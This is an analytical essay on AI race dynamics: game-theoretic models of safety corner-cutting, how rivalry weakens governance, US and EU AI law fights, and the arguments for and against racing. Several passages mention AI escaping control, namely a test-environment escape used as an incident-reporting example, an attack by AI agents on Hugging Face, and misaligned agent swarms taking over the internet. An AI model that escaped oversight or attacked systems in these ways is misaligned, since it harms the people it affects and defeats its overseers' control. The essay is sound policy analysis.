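| 22% | Both wait while one is ahead, and both use a weaker version if they draw level | 4% |
| 18% | The leader uses a weaker version and the laggard waits, but both use their most powerful version if they draw level | 9% |
| 16% | Both use their most powerful version at once | 17% |
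| 6% | Both use their most powerful version at once | 6% |

Reducing the danger of the most powerful version from 22 to 16 per cent makes a disaster more than four times as likely overall. Even at 6 per cent, the states face more overall danger than they did at 22 per cent, when fear made them wait. The jumps are sudden partly because the model has three knowledge levels, and real governments would probably adjust more gradually. The effect was milder in Gan's model of companies, where developers used part of a safety improvement to move faster but the chance of catastrophe still fell.

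Safety research helps more when the states are bitter enemies. If enmity in the example is 0.6, both states already use their most powerful version when the risk is 22 per cent. Lowering that risk to 16 per cent doesn't change their behaviour, so the overall chance of disaster falls from about 24 to 17 per cent.

The triple-risk paper recommends that states share methods for keeping AI under control even with their rivals, because no state benefits when a rival loses control of its AI. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share a method until it removes most of the danger. In their model, sharing a modest improvement is safest when rivals are already taking the greatest risks, which is also when governments are least likely to cooperate. Following either recommendation safely requires some idea of how governments would behave without the new method.

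### What states know about each other

Emery-Xu and colleagues apply most of the model by Armstrong and colleagues to two states, but add luck, so a small advantage no longer guarantees victory. In their version, decisiveness measures how reliably an advantage leads to victory. If two states are otherwise equal, one that gives up a tenth of full safety gains 0.1 in performance, which raises its chance of winning from 50 per cent to 55 per cent if decisiveness is 2, 65 per cent if it is 6 and 88 per cent if it is 20.

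As in Polborn's model of companies, greater decisiveness usually makes a race more dangerous. It also changes the effect of information. When two states learn each other's capabilities, both have less reason to cut safety if they are far apart, but both cut safety to get ahead if they are almost level.

Like Armstrong and colleagues, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that states are in more danger when they know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own, if decisiveness and enmity are both high. When decisiveness is lower, open information is safer. A state that learns it has a close rival then has little reason to cut safety, since luck may decide the race anyway, and a state that learns it is far behind can see that cutting safety is unlikely to win it the race. In their main example, with enmity at 0.9, open information becomes more dangerous once decisiveness rises above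 about 6.

The earlier warning about information therefore depends on how much luck there is in AI research. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early on, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high near the end. If they are right, openness would help at first but could become dangerous later. Governments may not know or agree on which stage they have reached. Exaggerated claims about progress can also increase the danger by convincing a government that a small sacrifice of safety will win the race.

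Secrecy also raises the danger, because a state that wrongly thinks it is behind may take risks to catch up. Soviet boasts about missile production had this effect on the United States in the 1950s.

In the model, both states do best when they know less. The race is safest when neither knows its own capability or its rival's, though it may be equally safe when each knows only its own. If neither capability is known, each state has an even chance of being ahead and cannot tell whether cutting safety would help. Real governments will rarely be this ignorant, though they may know very little about a technology that nobody has built yet.

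The race becomes even more dangerous if the loser can also cause a disaster, for example by testing its system before the winner finishes. A careful winner gets the full benefit of its care when only its precautions matter, but part of that benefit goes to the rival when both states' precautions count equally. Sharing the benefit can lower the level of safety each state chooses by as much as 45 per cent if enmity is 0.9 and neither state knows its capability. Military AI probably fits this version better than the original, because a state can have an accident with a weapon whether or not it built one first.

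Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the two states differ in how much they fear a disaster. They expect democracies to fear it more than autocracies do, and conclude that a democracy would take more risk against an autocracy than against another democracy. This conclusion depends on an assumption about how democracies value lives that the model does not test, but the mechanism would work between any two governments with different attitudes to risk.

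### Whether a national race defeats its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, examine the argument that the United States must race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all intellectual tasks. Its proponents assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that rival governments understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman do not defend these assumptions, but they argue that anyone who accepts them should expect a race to be extremely dangerous.

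One danger is war. If China believed that an American project would soon make its nuclear deterrent useless, it would have a reason to attack American data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons to try to keep the war small. The United States could avoid this risk if China did not understand what was at stake, but that contradicts the assumption that governments are well informed. The United States could try to keep the project secret, but it would probably be too large to hide. China might also hold back because it expected to win the race, but then an American victory would be far from certain.

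The state might also lose control of its own system. An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could threaten the country that built it. A decisive advantage would require very rapid progress, which would leave little time to learn how to control the system, and competition would shorten that time further. Even a superintelligence that stayed under control would give the people in charge of it enormous power at home, perhaps more than courts and elections could restrain.

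Katzke and Futerman conclude that rational states face an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma, so reliable inspection could prevent a race. They think inspection is feasible because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian uses of AI.

This conclusion also assumes that the danger is large enough to make trying to win alone less attractive than mutual restraint. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is. Suppose a government values winning alone at 4, mutual restraint at 3 and a catastrophe at 0. It prefers restraint only if racing against a restrained rival has more than a 25 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. At 10 per cent, racing is worth 3.6, and the game is again a prisoner's dilemma if the government would also rather race than be the only one to hold back. Inspection alone would then not be enough to secure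 restraint. The danger to democracy may not change this result, because the leaders making the decision could be the ones who gain power, and the danger does not apply to a government that is already autocratic.

### Defeat, war and loss of control

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also warns of war and loss of control. The third risk it describes is that the United States might lose a race it had helped to start. According to the paper, China is probably not yet racing for superintelligence.

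The paper argues that war could start through misjudgment as well as through a planned attack. Governments can count missiles and aircraft, but they have no reliable way to measure a rival's AI. Both sides in a crisis might therefore expect to win, and one might not know that the other had already broken into its computer networks. Fear of a disarming first strike could also make leaders quick to attack, even if such a strike were impossible.

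The paper is less confident than Katzke and Futerman that a state would attack its rival's AI programme. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and cyberattacks might not stop the programme. Neither the United States nor China seems likely to start a war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless research. An attack would become more likely if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, which gives the two countries another reason to fight.

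A race makes a loss of control more likely by leaving less time and money for safety research. It also makes governments more secretive and less willing to cooperate on safety. Even careful governments may disagree about what is safe, and the least cautious one could build a dangerous system while the others waited. This resembles Polborn's result for companies, except that no regulator could stop the least cautious government.

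### If being first brings only a gradual advantage

Katzke and Futerman use "decisive" to describe the size of the prize, while Emery-Xu and colleagues use it to describe how reliably a small lead wins the prize. A race to build a slightly better fighter jet could be decisive in the second sense but not the first.

If AI improved military power gradually, other states could keep up through their own research or by copying the leader. Katzke and Futerman accept that no state would then gain a decisive advantage. Their argument that a race defeats itself would no longer apply, but neither would the main reason to race for superintelligence. Their argument is therefore a strong reply to someone who expects the winner to dominate the world, but a weak one to someone who only wants the United States to stay ahead in chips, software and military AI, a broader policy that they treat as different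 from a race to superintelligence.

The triple-risk paper's argument depends less on the winner gaining a decisive advantage, because war could become more likely even if being first brought only a modest benefit. Losing would matter less if the loser could recover, and slower progress would give societies more time to learn to control AI. But automated weapons would still leave leaders less time to think, and governments would still misjudge each other's strength.

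The model by Stafford and colleagues requires only that being first is valuable enough to make a state accept risk. A smaller advantage from being first lowers enmity, because losing does less harm, so the laggard is less likely to gamble. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly expect little corner-cutting over a new fighter jet or tank, even between bitter rivals. But they add that the danger can become very high while enmity is still low if small leads decide the race or if both states can cause the disaster.

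In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that argues for a moratorium on superintelligence, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) study how the size of the winner's advantage affects the chances of a mutual pause. They assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and find that a smaller advantage makes a mutual pause more likely. More uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible has the same effect. A pause can still fail if the leading state fears a catastrophe but the trailing state sees a chance to take the lead.

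The incentive to race depends on how much better it is to win than to lose. Suppose that two equal states each have an even chance of winning, with no risk of catastrophe, if both are careful. If only one races, there is the same 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and otherwise it is certain to win. Victory is worth 1. If the loser gets nothing, being careful is worth 0.5 and racing is worth 0.85 minus 15 per cent of the harm from a catastrophe. Racing is therefore the better choice unless that harm would be more than about 2.3 times the value of victory. If the loser gets 70 per cent of the winner's benefit because the technology spreads, being careful is worth 0.85, and racing against a careful rival is the worse choice if a catastrophe would do any harm at all.

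Governments would have to make this calculation before they knew how large the advantage was. A state that expected the winner to dominate the world would race just as hard if it was wrong, and its rival would have to respond even if the rival expected only a modest advantage.

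## The case that competition displaces governance for the common benefit

Somebody has to create the remedies that these models recommend, whether an inspectorate, a treaty or a limit on speed. The crowding-out claim is that companies and states with close rivals refuse to create these remedies, weaken them or stop paying for them. This claim is hard to test because, even without a race, people neglect public goods and companies lobby against regulation.

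### Free-riding and rivalry

Suppose that any one of four companies can fund safety research that costs 3, and that all four can use the research, which is worth 2 to each. The industry as a whole would gain 8, but the company that paid would lose 1, so each company waits for another to pay. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) gives this free-riding as a reason why markets may supply too little AI safety.

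Now suppose the research is worth 4 to each company. A company that pays gains 1 even if nobody else contributes, so free-riding no longer prevents the research. But if each company counts 0.2 of every rival's gain as its own loss, a company that pays also counts a loss of 3 × 4 × 0.2 = 2.4, because its three rivals gain 4 each. Paying then yields 1 − 2.4 = −1.4, so none of them pays.

All four would still be better off if a common rule made them pay. Each would pay 3 for research worth 16, a gain of 13. Subtracting 0.2 × 39 = 7.8 for its rivals' gains leaves 5.2, compared with 0 if nobody paid. Rivalry has therefore created a prisoner's dilemma over research the companies would otherwise have funded voluntarily. Even mild rivalry can do this, since a company with three rivals loses by paying once it counts more than a twelfth of each rival's gain as its own loss.

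A free-rider is happy for a government to fund the research, and so is a company that counts 0.2 of its rivals' gains as a loss to itself, since it still gets 4 − 2.4 = 1.6. But a company that counts more than a third of each rival's gain as a loss would rather the research did not exist, even if it were free. Intense rivalry can thus give a company a reason to obstruct a public good, while free-riding only gives it a reason not to contribute.

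A company could also do the research and keep it secret. In the example, it would gain 1 instead of losing 1.4, so all four might do the same work separately. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) note in *Safeguarding the safeguards* that work on alignment, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended, is important commercially as well as for safety. Rivalry may therefore reduce how much of this research companies share more than how much they do. Companies are especially tempted to keep a discovery secret when it also makes AI more capable. Blomquist and colleagues give the example of better methods for interpreting what happens inside a model, which could improve oversight but also help developers build riskier systems.

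### Which public goods rivalry threatens most

The economist Scott Barrett (2007) sorts global public goods by whose effort they depend on. A defence against asteroids depends on the best single effort, because one country can build it for everyone. Limiting climate change depends on the total effort of many countries. Eradicating polio depends on the weakest effort, because the disease can spread again from the last country that has it. Three of the public goods at stake in AI fit these categories roughly as follows:

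| Public good | Depends mainly on | Likely effect of rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | The best single effort | Someone may still do it, but has a reason to keep it secret |
| Incident reporting | The total effort | Companies hide embarrassing accidents, so everyone learns less |
| Avoided catastrophe | The weakest effort | One reckless developer can undo the care taken by the rest |

Safety research is the least vulnerable to competition, because a single discovery can serve everyone and a valuable enough one is worth funding even if no one else contributes. In the four-company example, a company would fund shared research despite the rivalry if the research were worth more than 7.5 to each company. The research group AI Impacts (2016) puts the technical problem of controlling superintelligence in the same category as asteroid defence. It expects that governments in charge of AI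 development would make a substantial attempt to solve the problem if they were not racing.

Incident reporting needs many companies to take part. A company that reports how its AI system escaped from a test environment helps its competitors avoid the same mistake, but may lose customers. No single report is essential, so each company can tell itself that withholding its own report does little harm.

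Avoiding a catastrophe is only partly like eradicating polio. No country benefits from being the last to have polio, so richer countries can often solve the problem by paying for vaccines. But a developer may gain an advantage by skipping precautions. Avoiding a catastrophe therefore also requires what Barrett calls mutual restraint, in which everyone refrains from something tempting, such as testing nuclear weapons. Such agreements are hard to enforce but not hopeless. AI Impacts points out that no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, even when it would have brought a military advantage.

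Treaties can change the incentives. Anomaly (2009), in a review of Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, summarises Barrett's comparison of two environmental agreements. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, imposed trade sanctions on countries that stayed out once enough others had joined. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change set limits for only 38 wealthy countries, so more than 150 others could benefit without contributing. Anomaly considers this an incomplete explanation of the treaties' different outcomes, because ozone-damaging chemicals had cheap substitutes and fossil fuels did not, and because energy companies lobbied against limits. On his account, a rule is much easier to pass when compliance is cheap, and companies can block an expensive one for reasons unrelated to international rivalry.

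He also warns against calling something a public good merely because a moral theory recommends it. The same caution applies to AI laws. A badly designed law may do the public more harm than good, so the defeat of an AI law is evidence of crowding out only if the law would have served the common benefit.

### American law and the race with China

An American law slows American developers without slowing Chinese ones. If the United States leads by six months and a law delays its developers by six months, China catches up. This argument is strong against a rule that delays developers by months, but weak against a duty to publish safety procedures, which may occupy a few employees. American politicians and companies have often used the argument against state AI laws in general. The federal government's *AI Action Plan* website describes the country as "in a race to achieve global dominance" in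 AI.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI as part of President Trump's tax bill. Supporters argued that differing state laws would make it harder for American companies to compete with China (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate hearing that it was hard to imagine complying with 50 sets of rules. Daniel Castro, who directs a technology think tank, told StateScoop that the United States should not "shackle its AI companies" during a global race. The ban was the top priority for large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025).

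The Senate softened the proposal by tying it to federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* lists 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among its opponents. A compromise that would have shortened the ban to five years collapsed, and senators then voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the ban. The margin overstates the opposition, because even Ted Cruz, the ban's main sponsor in the Senate, voted to remove it once he had lost. The ban might have survived if he had kept the support of Marsha Blackburn, a Republican who wanted to protect children and musicians.

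Another attempt, through the annual defence bill, failed in December 2025. President Trump then signed an executive order that instructed the attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband money. The order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), begins by linking American leadership in AI to "dominance across many domains". Its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), instead emphasises the cost of complying with inconsistent state laws.

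An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but it can pressure states. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on suits by Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department. The new law relies on notices, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said it removed many safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The original act mainly concerned discrimination in automated decisions about matters such as jobs and loans, so its replacement is little evidence of how lawmakers treat the dangers of frontier AI.

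Some members of Congress have since moved in the other direction. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, and that a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. They introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It would have applied to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it would have barred states from adding requirements for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

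Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Trahan then published an outline of a revised bill that would override only state laws weaker than the federal rules. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that she might proceed without Obernolte. The bill would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. State governors of both parties want Congress to preserve their authority to protect consumers, workers and children, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* (2026).

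Opponents of regulation spent heavily on these fights. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch a political fund called Leading the Future with more than $100 million. Meta put $65 million into politics for the 2026 elections and then took back $25 million, according to a journalist quoted by Mowshowitz. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. The spending shows how much the companies care about the rules, but not that it decided the outcome. The ban on state laws failed despite support from some of the country's richest companies.

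### Laws that passed anyway

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The law requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. New York followed with the RAISE Act and Illinois with SB 315. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei describes all three as transparency legislation and writes that Anthropic supported them. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 even though the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, had asked him to veto it.

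These laws contradict the strongest form of the crowding-out claim, that competition prevents any common-benefit rules from being made. Three apply to companies at the centre of the race, and the legislatures passed them while the federal government was warning about China.

But they do little to slow developers down. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a tougher bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. OpenAI had opposed the bill, arguing that it would slow innovation and drive engineers and companies out of the state. SB 53 also sets a high threshold for what counts as catastrophic. Mowshowitz criticises Anthropic's draft federal bill for copying that threshold, which he gives as 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. He argues that the threshold would have excluded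 the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The European Union's record is also mixed. Its AI Act of 2024 set duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, that were due to begin in August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, and the EU adopted a postponement in 2026. The Commission said the technical standards companies needed were not ready. It was also trying to make Europe more competitive after Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, blamed regulation in a 2024 report for part of Europe's weakness in technology.

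The delay affects companies that sell or use AI for sensitive decisions, most of which are not trying to build the most powerful models. The separate duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can demand information, test models and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the EU had postponed the rules because it feared losing the frontier race, it would have had more reason to delay these duties than the ones for recruitment software. However, Europe has few frontier developers, so strict rules for them mostly burden foreign companies, which a competitive government might find attractive.

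### The AI summits

Governments have discussed AI safety at a series of summits. At Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration warning that frontier AI could cause serious or even catastrophic harm. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks.

The next host, France, called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit and used it to advertise more than €100 billion of planned investment in AI. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain declined. The American vice president, JD Vance, told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry and that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future. The British government objected for nearly the opposite reason,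 saying that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Only the American refusal fits well with the claim that competition crowds out governance.

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. The United States, China and more than 80 other countries endorsed its closing declaration, but the commitments were voluntary. The summits had gained signatories without setting a binding limit on any developer. Their names had also changed, from "safety" to "action" and then "impact".

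Rivalry is only one explanation for this change. In a foreword to the 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, writes that safety for India and other developing countries is closely tied to inclusion and institutional readiness, and calls for fair access to computing power and data. A country without frontier developers can reasonably care more about access to AI than about the pace of frontier research abroad. Blomquist and colleagues warn that such countries may see safety requirements as an obstacle to their development, as many saw limits on emissions. If the agenda changed as more countries gained influence over it, the new one might serve the common benefit better than the original did.

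International work on the science of AI safety has continued despite competition. More than 100 experts contributed to the report by Bengio and colleagues, with guidance from experts nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The report lists China among these, but not the United States. This matches Barrett's categories, because a scientific assessment can succeed without the leading country, whereas an agreement to limit frontier AI would achieve little without it.

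International rules could still emerge despite weak summits. Blomquist and colleagues note that safety rules for nuclear power, aviation and food began within countries or regions and became international later. The laws in California and Europe could be an early stage of the same process. But that process took decades for aviation, and developers might move their work to places with looser rules in the meantime.

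### OpenAI's promises and the windfall clause

Companies can also commit themselves to the common benefit. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. The charter's example of a typical trigger is a better-than-even chance of success within two years. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this is a promise to behave as if enmity were zero.

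The promise is hard to apply when several companies are only months apart. OpenAI alone decides whether a rival is close enough and shares its values, and it stands to lose billions of dollars by deciding that one qualifies. A company with that incentive might sincerely intend to keep the promise and still never find a rival that meets the conditions.

OpenAI also changed a more concrete commitment, its limit on investors' returns. It began as a non-profit in 2015 and in 2019 created a subsidiary that could take investment. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond the limit would go to the non-profit. In May 2025 Altman told employees that this arrangement had made sense when one AGI effort might dominate, but did not with many strong AI companies. In October 2025 OpenAI replaced it with ordinary shares in a public benefit corporation. The non-profit,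 now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the board and received about 26 per cent of the shares.

A simplified calculation shows what the public may have lost. Suppose investors put in a total of $1 billion, with returns limited to 100 times that amount, and the company eventually pays out $1,000 billion. Under the old arrangement, the investors would get $100 billion and the non-profit $900 billion. Under the new one, the non-profit's 26 per cent share gives it $260 billion. If the company pays out only $100 billion, the non-profit gets $26 billion instead of nothing. The new arrangement is better for the non-profit if total payouts stay below about $135 billion, and worse above that. The old limit was mainly meant to share the extreme profits that AGI might bring, and OpenAI gave it up.

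OpenAI's removal of its limit on investors' returns is some of the best evidence for crowding out, because its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave competition as a reason for it. Investors prefer unlimited returns, so a company that limits them may raise less money than rivals that do not. But Altman's explanation is also convenient, since a company that wanted to pay its owners more would have had a motive to remove the limit even without rivals. The restructuring also did not remove every public commitment, because the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured conditions that put safety decisions under the non-profit's oversight.

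Under a related proposal, companies would commit to sharing extreme profits before anyone knows who will earn them. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of the University of Oxford, published this proposal, the windfall clause, in 2020. A company that signs it promises to donate part of its profits above a very high level, such as 1 per cent of world output (now roughly $1 trillion a year). In one version, the company would donate 1 per cent of profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of world output, 20 per cent of profits between 1 and 10 per cent, and half of anything above that. The promise costs little today because no company's profits are close to 1 per cent of world output.

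Sharing the prize could also make a race safer, since losing would be less painful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* found that firms in its model gain by joining a scheme to share it under a wide range of conditions, and join more often when competition is more dangerous. The clause has remained a proposal. A company that signed it alone would offer investors a smaller share of the most valuable outcome. OpenAI decided it could no longer do something close to this. If every company had to sign, none would be at a disadvantage in raising money, but that would require the kind of common rule that, on this argument, competition prevents.

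### Competition, lobbying or ideology?

Companies oppose expensive rules even in industries where there is no race. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members are technology companies, estimates that overriding state AI laws would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government by 2035, mostly in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the group's assumptions. The estimate concerns cost rather than competition with China, so an industry with no foreign competitors could make the same argument.

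Competition between American companies is also a poor explanation for their opposition to rules that would bind all of them. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, competing companies have a selfish reason to welcome a common rule. Some do want a single national standard. At a debate covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), the association's president, Matt Schruers, said the aim was a consistent national approach, not the removal of state laws for its own sake. But the 2025 ban would have stopped state regulation without replacing it with federal rules. Only foreign competition, ordinary cost-cutting or a general dislike of regulation can explain support for the ban.

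American chip policy casts doubt on foreign competition as the whole explanation. In December 2025, the same month as the order against state laws, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that the decision followed months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive. By May 2026 officials had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. A government that put its lead over China first would be unlikely to oppose state disclosure laws while approving these sales. Supporters reply that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. But if competition with China can be used to justify both restricting and selling chips, it cannot explain why a government chooses one over the other.

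Domestic politics explains some of the changes better than the rivalry with China does. The FRONTIER Act began to protect stricter state laws within weeks of the Democrats' election victory, while the rivalry remained much the same. The election was probably not the only cause, because the AI incidents of 2026 had also made regulation more popular. Republican governors helped to defeat the 2025 ban because they wanted to keep their states' powers.

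Early AI laws may also have been weak because the danger was uncertain. Amodei says that in 2023 and 2024 it was hard to persuade policymakers to regulate risks that had not yet appeared, and hard to know which rules would work. Anthropic therefore supported transparency first, and now wants mandatory testing and a government power to block dangerous models. Bengio and colleagues call this problem an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may lock in ineffective rules and waiting may leave society unprotected. On this view, weak early laws were sensible given how little was known, and stronger laws should follow as the evidence improves.

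If competition is crowding out governance, legislatures should instead keep passing rules that burden developers little, such as disclosure and incident reporting, but not rules that could delay a model by months. The White House Accord fits this prediction because it does not limit the speed of AI development. The state laws fit it too, but uncertainty would explain them equally well. A federal law that allowed the government to hold back a leading American model, passed while Chinese developers were close behind, would be much harder to explain by crowding out. Congress had not passed such a law by early December 2026.

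## The case that the race has to be won

A government that refuses to hold back its own developers may believe that it is protecting everyone. It may see a hostile state with the most powerful AI as the worst outcome, and accept the drawbacks of moving fast to prevent it. Some people who make this argument think AI is not very dangerous, while others think it could be catastrophic and want their own side to lead partly for that reason. Both groups oppose a halt by one country alone, but they disagree about the purpose of a lead.

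### If the danger is small

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) has the heading "Winning the Race" and opens with a statement by President Trump that national security requires "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Its three pillars are innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security (Ford, 2025, *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*). In the White House's announcement of the plan (2025), Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that "Winning the AI Race is non-negotiable." AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists safety work among the plan's priorities, including evaluations, biosecurity and interpretability (the study of how models produce their outputs). The plan treats this work as something to do while racing, not as a reason to slow down.

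Trump went further in September 2026, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" raising "things that won't happen". He did not want to give up the American lead over China and said that winning would itself help to deal with the risks. Antena 3's *SUA și China nu vor colabora pentru dezvoltarea AI* reports that later that month, after a visit by President Xi Jinping, he said he would rather not combine American and Chinese work on AI, because a country that is ahead does not open its doors to the one behind.

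Trump's tone then changed somewhat. At an October rally he said AI could become "too 'super'" and that people had to keep an eye on it, according to 1news.az's *Trump calls for keeping an eye on AI*. In November he told Asian and Pacific leaders that AI had "some bad elements" but that he would oppose "anything to control or stifle" it, The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports.

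If AI poses little danger, rushing does almost no harm, so even a small advantage over China justifies it. Trump's claim that winning helps with the risks holds only if the winner uses its position to make AI safer and has time to do so before its own systems cause a disaster.

### If the danger is large

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for that step in *Situational Awareness*, an essay published in June 2024. He expected AI systems to take over AI research within a few years and make a decade of progress in about a year. This would produce superintelligence, which he thought would give its owner a decisive military advantage. He also thought the safety risk would be greatest during this period, because researchers would have to control systems much more capable than the ones they had studied.

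Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to build up a lead so that it could use part of it for safety work. A country with a two-year lead could stop for six months to do that work and still be well ahead, but a country with a two-month lead could not. He particularly stressed security, since a rival that steals a finished model erases the lead at once. He also expected the government to take charge of the work eventually. Once clearly ahead, the United States could offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for limits on the technology.

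Amodei (2026) also accepts the danger. In September, he warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet. He wants to slow down, but only within limits, because he believes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

Amodei makes a military argument, comparing a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. He also fears that AI could make dictatorship permanent. Authoritarian governments have always needed many people to watch, arrest and shoot others, and those people sometimes refuse. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, argues that AI could end the need for such people. The paper points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring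 of communications, and to China's sale of such technology to other governments.

The critical essay *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* replies that a state is authoritarian because of how it treats its own people, which does not make it a threat to others. It notes that Amodei himself expects the Chinese people to suffer most. This is a fair objection to treating every autocracy as an aggressor, but it does not answer the military argument, which would apply to any hostile state with a large enough advantage.

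Anthropic's paper also accepts a premise of the case against racing, that close competition with Chinese developers would discourage both testing and regulation. It concludes that the United States should get far enough ahead to escape this pressure. Someone who fears the race could accept the same premise and conclude that the two countries should agree to slow down.

### The choice as a calculation

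The disagreement becomes clearer with numbers. The payoffs are those used by Armstrong and colleagues: 1 for success, 0 for disaster and 1 − e for a rival's success, where e is enmity. Suppose for now that a state that goes fast is certain to finish first. Going fast is then worth the chance that haste ends safely. Going slowly is worth

(chance of staying ahead × safety with care) + (chance that the rival overtakes × rival's safety × (1 − e))

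Suppose a state that hurries has a 0.85 chance of building safe AI, and one that takes care has a 0.95 chance. The rival's chance is also 0.85, and it has a 30 per cent chance of overtaking a careful leader. Enmity is how much less the state values a rival's safe success than its own. If enmity is 0.5, going slowly is worth 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.7925. Going fast is worth 0.85, so the state should race. If enmity is 0.1, going slowly is worth 0.8945, so the state should slow down. Racing becomes the better choice when enmity rises above about 0.27. Two officials could agree about the danger and the Chinese threat to the American lead, and still disagree about what to do because one of them minds a Chinese success more.

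Changing the other numbers shows which beliefs matter:

| What the state believes | Fast | Slow | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example, enmity 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.79 | Fast |
| Enmity 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.89 | Slow |
| Enmity 0.1, but the rival's safety is only 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.80 | Fast |
| Enmity 0.5, but the rival has only a 15% chance of overtaking | 0.85 | 0.87 | Slow |
| Little danger: safety is 0.99 fast, 0.995 slow and 0.99 for the rival, with enmity 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.96 | Fast |
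| Great danger: safety is 0.6 fast, 0.9 slow and 0.6 for the rival, with enmity 1 | 0.60 | 0.63 | Slow |

A state that sees little danger races even if it would hardly mind the rival winning. A state that thinks being careful would raise the probability of a safe outcome from 0.6 to 0.9 slows down, even if it considers the rival's victory as bad as a disaster. Between these extremes, a state might also race because it thinks the rival is careless.

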